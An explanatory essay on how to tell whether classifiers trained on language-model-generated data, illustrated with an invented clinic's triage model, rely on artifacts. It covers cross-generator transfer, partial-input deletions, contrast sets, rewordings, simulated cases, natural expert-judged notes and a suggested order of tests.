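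These are also tasks that most fluent speakers can do, and individual words often reveal the answer. For example, a text about a football match is about sport whoever wrote it. Expert judgments depend more on how facts combine, which leaves more room for a model to rely on artifacts. The shortfall could therefore be larger and the ranking less reliable for expert cases, but *RoSE* did not test this.

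Cross-generator scores can even rank models in the wrong order for human cases, as they did for Habibullah and colleagues' two Qwen-trained search models. The same happened with the inference classifiers that Proebsting and Poliak trained without the captions. When each classifier's accuracy is averaged over the other two models' sentences, the one trained on Llama-2's sentences comes first (75.5%), followed by Mistral's (74.5%) and GPT-4's (70.5%). On the human-written sentences, GPT-4's came first and Mistral's last. This is an extreme case because those classifiers could learn only artifacts, but reliance on artifacts is what a tester is worried about.

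Studies that use synthetic questions to compare finished systems have had mixed results too. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search systems tended to score higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, although their rankings agreed moderately to well with those from human-based tests. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that retrieve documents and then have a language model write an answer. Tests with synthetic questions ranked retrieval settings much as tests with human questions did, but they ranked the language models inconsistently. One suggested reason is that GPT-4o wrote the questions, and their style may have favoured its own answers.

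### Fallacies in health claims

In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) studied a task closer to expert judgment. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4 to identify which of nine fallacies appears in a health claim that misuses a scientific study. Each item contains the claim, an accurate finding from the study, further context and the faulty assumption that connects the finding to the claim. They used training items written by four OpenAI models and tested each version of Phi-4 on 454 items written by people.

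| Source of the training items | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.550 | 66.7% |
| o3 | 0.621 | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.653 | 75.1% |
| o4-mini | 0.690 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.705 | 76.4% |

Training on items from each of the four generators improved performance. Training on meaningless filler text paired with real answers lowered F1 to 0.512, so the improvement depended on the items' content.

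The differences between the generators are less certain. When Poliakov and Shvai varied only the number of items they requested from o4-mini, F1 ranged from 0.622 to 0.690, almost as widely as it did across the four generators. They report one training run for each setting. With 454 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and F1 is noisier because it gives every fallacy equal weight, including one that occurs only six times in the test. They also chose the number of items and the generator by their scores on the test set, which slightly inflates the best result. All four generators belong to one developer, so the comparison provides little evidence about different model families. Nobody trained a model on one generator's items and tested it on another's, so it is unknown whether a transfer score would have predicted this order.

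The test items are not natural cases either. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) built *Missci* from real-world false claims in fact-checking articles. Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, wrote out the faulty assumptions, which people who spread such claims online rarely state, and paraphrased the relevant parts of the studies. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) describes a more realistic version with passages from the original studies, but the fact-checking models in that paper could not use those passages to refute the claims.

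The students' habits may have made the test easier. They agreed moderately on which fallacy applied (0.52, where 1 is perfect), and they often used "fallacy of exclusion", which means ignoring important evidence, when nothing else fitted. Yet training on GPT-5's items raised a Llama 2 model's F1 on this vague category from 0.11 to 0.95. The model may have learned to compare the claim with the evidence, but it may also have learned a pattern in how the students worded these assumptions. The generators could have copied that wording, because their prompts included some of the students' items and asked for text with a similar structure. A human-written test set can therefore share artifacts with synthetic training data if the generator saw examples from the same source.

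### Which kinds of case the training data covers

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for detecting high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four generators from different developers wrote the training conversations, and fourteen separate datasets served as tests. The test datasets contain much real text, such as medical transcripts, but language models supplied or checked the labels, so a probe could score higher by making the same mistakes of judgment as those models.

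Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For example, high-stakes situations can arise in a surgeon's notes or in a chat with a patient. Checkervarty trained probes on generated conversations of one kind and tested them on the other kinds, first in generated conversations and then in the separate datasets. The table gives the median AUROC.

| Concept | Generated conversations | Separate datasets |
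|---|---|---|
| high stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the synthetic test overstated every score by 0.13 to 0.18. The comparison covers transfer between kinds of case, not between generators, and with only three concepts the orders could match by chance. Still, because the same probes were scored on both tests, it is an unusually direct example of a correct ranking with inflated scores.

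Checkervarty mainly asked how many examples a probe needs, measured as the number at which it has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high stakes and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. The test dataset explained 42% to 45% of the variation in this number (on a log scale), mostly through the concept it belonged to, while the generator explained 3% to 5%. Within any one kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 generated examples were enough for half the improvement under all three concepts. The concepts differed in how much examples of one kind improved a probe on the others. When Checkervarty left out the kind that matched the test, high-stakes probes kept 95% of their improvement, but instruction probes kept only 67%.

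The generator still mattered a great deal for accuracy on instructions, the hardest concept. With 590 examples and a prompt that listed the kinds of conversation, instruction probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text and 0.71 with Nemotron-3-Ultra's. The best generator also changed with the task and the amount of data. Llama 3.3 70B gave the best probes for high-stakes conversations and the worst for harmful replies. For instructions, DeepSeek led with 590 examples but trailed Llama by 0.08 with 80. Developers therefore should not choose a generator based on its ranking on a different task or in a small pilot.

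Missing kinds of case are also easy to overlook in a transfer matrix. If the clinic's list of specifications contains no eye complaints, none of the generators will write any. Every model could then transfer well between generators, but no score in the matrix would cover the first patient with sudden loss of vision.

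## Which other tests can catch shared artifacts?

Swapping generators did not expose the invented clinic's sentence model, which relied on a reassuring last sentence and scored 90% on every generator's cases. To catch it, a tester has to separate that sentence from the medical evidence. The tester can delete the evidence, change the evidence but keep the sentence, or find cases by a writer who doesn't share the generators' habit of adding it.

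### Deleting the decisive findings

Partial-input tests were easy to set up for inference data because researchers could leave out the premise, which was a separate sentence. In a patient summary, the evidence and the habits are mixed in the same prose, so the tester asks a doctor to list the findings that decide each kind of referral, deletes every sentence that mentions one, and trains a new model on the rest. A model trained on whole summaries might do badly on stripped ones just because they look unfamiliar. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out these steps for datasets in general, including training from scratch.

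In the clinic, the reassuring sentence remains after the deletion, so the new model scores about 90% on summaries that no longer contain enough for a doctor to judge. The test needs only one generator and no real patients. Most of the effort goes into making the doctor's list and checking that the deletions are complete. A tester could borrow the scheme in *MedClarify* (2026), which sorts the information in a case into six categories, such as symptoms, laboratory tests and social history, and hides one category at a time. That experiment measured how much accuracy an existing model lost, not whether the remaining text reveals the label.

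The wrong baseline can spoil the result, because a patient's age may legitimately predict urgency. The tester should train another model on only the details that the specification fixed and the deletion left in place, such as age and complaint. If the model trained on the stripped text scores better than this one, the generator has added either an artifact or a finding that the doctor forgot to list.

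Second, deleting findings can itself reveal the label. If urgent summaries lose four sentences and routine ones lose one, length alone may predict the label, so the tester should remove equal amounts from both. Replacing each finding with "not specified" doesn't solve this, because a model could count the replacements. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses both methods and warns that deleting "no chest pain" leaves it unknown whether the patient has chest pain, which is different from saying that he has it.

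A low score does not prove that the dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues showed this by hiding one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis of each SNLI example. Only the two words together revealed the label, so a model given both sentences could score 100%, but testing either sentence alone would not expose the code. They also found a natural example, in which adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a word like "camera" doesn't help a person decide whether a boy is crying. In clinical cases, the test would miss textbook presentations, because it deletes the classic symptoms along with everything else a doctor would use.

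A high score shows only that the clues are there. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether a model that sees both sentences still depends on them. They took 300 SNLI examples that simpler models had answered correctly, mostly with the help of such clues, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. They did the same for 300 examples from a related task. The full model was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test, so it was clearly using the premise. But its accuracy was only 42% on examples where the edit changed the label from "might be true" to "must be true". The clues may still have influenced it there, though those examples could also have been harder.

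### Edits that should reverse the judgment

Srikanth and Rudinger's method is a version of the *contrast set*, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert edits a test case so that its correct answer changes. The edit should be small enough to keep the original's artifacts, which then point to the wrong label.

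In the clinic example, a doctor might edit an urgent summary, changing sudden loss of vision in one eye to blur that has slowly worsened over two years, with a cataract already diagnosed. The case is now routine, but the summary still has no reassuring last sentence. The model that relies on that sentence gives both versions the same answer, so it gets the edited version right only if it got the original wrong. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, and it never gets both versions right. A model that uses the symptoms should still score about 70% on the edited cases if they are no harder than the originals. It would get both versions right for between 40% and 70% of the patients.

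Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets in which a model gets every version right its *contrast consistency*. They made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored lower on all of them than on the original tests. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and F1 on a reading test that involves arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The edited examples might just have been harder, so they also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that someone else had edited. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

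Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, but edits for a grammar task took 15 minutes each. Clinical edits would probably take closer to 15 minutes, and at that rate a doctor would need 25 hours to make 100 edits.

Having a language model make the edits is risky. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest plausible clinical change that would alter the answer to an exam question. For one question, it changed a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, which did not alter the answer. An automated judge still gave the edit 5 out of 5 for plausibility. Using a model also means that only the edited versions contain machine-written text, the same problem as in *HalluPeer*.

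Some medical benchmarks already use paired cases. One example in *MedEinst* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes a single item of the patient's history, from a collapsed lung to a deep vein thrombosis, and leaves the long list of symptoms unchanged. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, each with a small change that alters the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82.0% of the original cases correctly but got both cases right in 60.8% of the pairs. Across eight setups, the gap between these two rates was 16 to 28 percentage points.

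Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the gap to models sticking to the first diagnosis when the facts change, but much of it could come from having to get both cases right. A model that is right 82% of the time on each case, with unrelated errors, gets both right 67% of the time. Their results for GPT-4o with their own reference-lookup method support this explanation. GPT-4o failed the altered case in 60 of the 167 pairs where it had diagnosed the original correctly and in 18 of the 50 where it had not. Both rates are 36%, so it was no more likely to fail the altered case when it had diagnosed the original correctly.

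The clinic's developer can make the same comparison, and it is more informative with only two labels. A model that relies on an artifact will fail the edited version much more often after getting the original right than after getting it wrong, whereas the two failure rates will be similar if the edited cases are just hard for the model.

Edits can also expose shared mistakes of judgment, because the expert decides the new label. A doctor could change an ordinary headache to a sudden, severe one that has since eased, then check whether the model still classifies the case as routine. This only works if the doctor thinks of that change. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, since that biases the set towards that model's weaknesses.

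### Rewordings that should not change it

The tester should pair these edits with changes that a doctor would ignore. A script can add "She was comfortable throughout the visit" to the end of every urgent summary, or delete the last sentence of every routine summary if a doctor agrees that it contains no evidence. The sentence model would change its answer for most of the altered summaries.

A rewording test takes far less work than a contrast set, because the labels stay the same and nobody has to invent new medical facts. But it tests only habits the tester already suspects. A paraphrase by another language model covers more habits at once, but it can keep the reassuring sentence or add new habits. Using only one kind of edit can also give misleading results, because a model that always answers "urgent" passes every rewording test, and a model that changes its answer after any edit can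 score well on a contrast set.

### Does synthetic training strengthen shortcuts?

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a known shortcut by using a dataset on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) did this for the shortcut of assuming that a sentence must be true if all its words appear in the premise. For example, the premise "the nurse called the surgeon" contains every word of "the surgeon called the nurse" but doesn't imply it. HANS, an existing test set, includes many such pairs.

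In one study, researchers trained Llama-2-7B on between 0 and 391,722 examples from MultiNLI, then trained it further on up to 73,080 synthetic examples. They expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, but this clearly happened at only one of the six starting points. HANS scores also fell for the model that started with the most human data, but the amount of synthetic data had no steady effect. In most settings, adding human data raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than adding synthetic data.

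The shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, where "must be true" was correct for 92% of examples with full word overlap, than in the human data, where it was correct for 90%. Full overlap was more than twice as common among the synthetic "must be true" examples as among the human ones (3.9% against 1.6%), but it was also more common under the other labels. Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased synthetic set in which every "must be true" example had full overlap and no other example did. After a model was trained on this set, its accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero.

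So synthetic text does not always strengthen shortcuts, and the effect depends on how strongly the shortcut predicts the label in the training data. The experiment offers limited reassurance about expert cases. Its generator was another copy of Llama-2-7B that had learned from MultiNLI to imitate crowd workers. A chat model writing urgent summaries has no such human examples to keep it close to real notes. HANS also tests for shortcuts already known from human-written data, so it would not reveal a new one, such as a reassuring last sentence.

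### Cases from templates and simulators

A tester can also generate cases without a language model. For the clinic, doctors would write a table showing how often each symptom occurs with each condition. A program would draw a patient from the table and print the findings in fixed sentences. These summaries wouldn't end with reassurance unless the tester added it, so the sentence model would label every patient urgent and score 50%.

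*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) is a large public example. Doctors extracted typical and atypical presentations of diseases from medical papers, and software used them to simulate patients and list the possible diagnoses. According to *CLIMB* (2026), which builds on it, the dataset has almost 1.3 million records covering 49 conditions that involve a cough, a sore throat or difficulty breathing. Each record draws on 110 possible symptoms and 113 items of medical history. The dataset costs little to use, but if it doesn't cover a developer's task, the developer needs doctors to build a new table of disease presentations.

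A model trained on flowing prose may score low on template cases only because it handles lists of findings poorly. To check, the tester can extract the findings from generator A's test cases and put them into the same fixed sentences. If the model does well on these but badly on the simulated patients, the format is not the problem, and the cause is probably A's choice of patients. If it does badly on both, the tester still can't tell whether the model relies on A's wording or has trouble with the format. Training it briefly on some template cases and testing it again would help distinguish the two.

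A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulator's table comes from the same medical literature that language models learn from, so both may favour textbook patients. The table can also contain the generators' mistakes, such as treating a headache that has eased as routine. Simulated cases therefore expose habits of wording much better than habits of case design.

Simulated cases also make it easy to see which findings a model uses, because each finding is a separate field. Liao and colleagues gave five open models different subsets of the findings in 500 *DDXPlus* cases. Five medical reviewers then judged 130 effects of findings, alone or combined, on the models' preferred diagnoses, and considered 11 of them invalid. The researchers deliberately chose suspicious effects, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. In some of the invalid effects, the absence of recent travel made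 a model favour an asthma attack. Testing findings one at a time would have detected none of the 11, and testing pairs would have detected 4, which is a good reason to vary more than one finding at a time.

### Cases from base models

A base model has not had the assistant training that seems to cause some shared habits, such as heavy use of participial clauses. A tester can show it several real or published summaries and let it write another. It is better to let the model write any case and have doctors judge the result, because asking for an urgent case would again make the model write to fit a label.

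If a model scores well on tuned generators' cases but badly on the base model's, it may rely on patterns that come from assistant training. The gap could also arise because the base model's cases are incoherent or its patients are harder to judge. A good score on the base model's cases would not rule out reliance on patterns from web text. The summaries used as examples also affect the result, as the convergence on well-known metaphors showed. The test takes a lot of doctors' time for what it reveals, because they must discard the unusable cases and label the rest. If the clinic can obtain real notes, that time is better spent on those.

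### Natural cases judged by experts

Doctors who write cases on request can take the same shortcuts as generators, because both start from the label and choose details to fit it. A doctor writing a real note describes an actual patient instead, so the habits that come from writing to fit a label can't predict the label in real notes.

Research on inference datasets supports this distinction but also shows its limits. The clues in SNLI's made-to-order hypotheses did not help on JOCI's ready-made pairs, but Zhang and colleagues found that some of them worked on SICK, another collection of ready-made pairs, where the hypothesis-only model reached an AUROC of 0.63. A similar model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

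Real notes can also leak the answer. A doctor who has already decided to call an ambulance may write a longer note, or mention the ambulance. The tester should cut everything written after the decision. At least two doctors should then judge each case from the text that the model will see, without knowing what happened to the patient. A third can settle disagreements, and the rate of disagreement shows how well any model could be expected to do.

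A small set is enough to reveal a large failure. For accuracy p on n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 8 points for 100 cases and 4 points for 400. Suppose a model scores 90% on synthetic cases and 65% on 100 natural ones. The margin is then 9 points, so its true accuracy on natural cases is probably between 56% and 74%, far below 90%. If it scores 85% on the natural cases instead, the margin is 7 points, and the tester can't say that it does worse on them. With 400 natural cases, the margin around 85% shrinks to 3.5 points, which is just enough to show a difference.

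If two doctors spend three minutes each on a summary, 100 cases take ten hours of their time. Finding the urgent cases may take longer. If 5% of the clinic's patients are urgent, 100 consecutive notes will include about five urgent cases, which is too few to show whether the model misses emergencies. Collecting 50 would mean searching about 1,000 notes. Even with 50, the margin of error for urgent patients alone is 11 percentage points at 80% accuracy. A test set with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases also makes false alarms look like a smaller share of all alarms than they would be in the clinic, so the tester should calculate the expected precision from the clinic's real proportions.

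### What a drop on natural cases means

A lower score on natural cases does not prove that the model learned artifacts, because a model that learned the right medical reasons could also lose points on them. Real patients may be harder to judge because more of them are borderline, and some will have complaints that the training cases never covered. Doctors also write differently from generators. Their notes contain abbreviations, lack some test results and record which symptoms a patient does not have.

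One way to separate the causes is to have generator A rewrite the natural cases in its own style, keeping every finding and the doctors' labels. A should do this twice, once without knowing the label and once after being told it. Suppose the scores are:

| Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A's synthetic cases | 90% |
| natural cases, rewritten by A with the label | 84% |
| natural cases, rewritten by A without the label | 72% |
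| natural cases as doctors wrote them | 66% |

The first drop of 6 points is mostly due to the patients, since A wrote both sets and was given the labels for both. It reflects differences in difficulty and coverage, which the tester can separate by scoring each complaint on its own. The last 6 points come from the way doctors document cases. The 12 points in the middle are the most worrying, because the patients and the writer are the same and the only change is whether A was given the label. Either A added clues that reveal the label, or it altered the evidence to fit the label. A doctor has to compare the two versions to rule out altered evidence.

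Because both rewritten versions describe the same patients, the 12-point difference is less noisy than a difference between two separate sets of patients. If the model is right about 15 of 100 patients only in the version with the label and about 3 only in the other version, the margin of error is about 8 points.

The design has weaknesses. Even when A does not know the label, it may guess it and end the summary with reassurance if the patient seems routine. The student then benefits from A's judgment, and the 12 points understate the artifact. Rewriting can also make a confusing note clearer and the case easier, so the last drop may reflect difficulty as well as documentation. Repeating the exercise with generator B would show whether the middle drop comes from a habit both generators share.

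### Why realistic cases are not enough

Asking clinicians whether synthetic cases look real is easier than collecting natural cases, but it measures something different. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write 16,500 descriptions of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. For the most detailed version, they diagrammed how each imaginary patient's memories, triggers, beliefs and coping strategies affect one another, and required the text to express those relationships. They then asked 100 clinicians whether a person or an AI had written each description in a sample.

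Clinicians thought 85% of the detailed descriptions were written by humans, compared with 22% of those generated from little more than the patient's background, type of trauma and severity. They did not suspect any of the detailed descriptions by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Oren and colleagues still warn that models trained on these texts "will inherit our generators' rhetorical patterns", and advise against using them to train decision tools for patient care.

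The warning is compatible with the 85% because a clinician reads one description at a time, while artifacts, as Feng and colleagues point out, show up only across a whole dataset. The clinicians here also could not have compared cases with different diagnoses, since every patient had the same disorder.

The 85% is also hard to interpret as a measure of realism. The clinicians rated only machine-written descriptions, so nobody knows how often they would have mistaken real ones for AI. The more convincing descriptions were also more alike across models, with an average similarity between different models' descriptions of the same patient of 0.79 in the detailed version and 0.74 in the basic one. This increase is partly intended, because a fuller specification fixes more of the facts. But a developer who uses tighter specifications to improve realism may also get generators that agree more,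 which makes a cross-generator test easier to pass.

### An order for the tests

The clinic's developer should start with low-effort tests whose results can still be used to change the training data, and save the natural cases for a model that has passed those tests.

1. Request natural cases straight away, because permission and labelling take the longest. Set them aside unseen.
2. Compare length, layout and give-away words between urgent and routine cases, then run the partial-input test on each generator's cases. If the label is still predictable, change the prompts and generate again before training anything else.
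3. Train the models and run the cross-generator matrix. This catches generator-specific artifacts, which would otherwise confuse the later results.
4. Try scripted rewordings, then about 100 expert edits, half from urgent to routine and half the other way. Include conditions that the doctors think a language model might misjudge.
5. Add template cases if the earlier results leave it unclear whether the model relies on wording. Use base-model cases only if natural ones are out of reach.
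6. Score the final model on 100 natural cases. A large drop is enough to stop a release. If the result is close to the minimum the clinic would accept, label 300 more.
7. Rewrite the natural cases only if the score drops, to find out what to fix. After fixing it, use fresh natural cases for the next test, since the developer has now tuned the model to the old ones.
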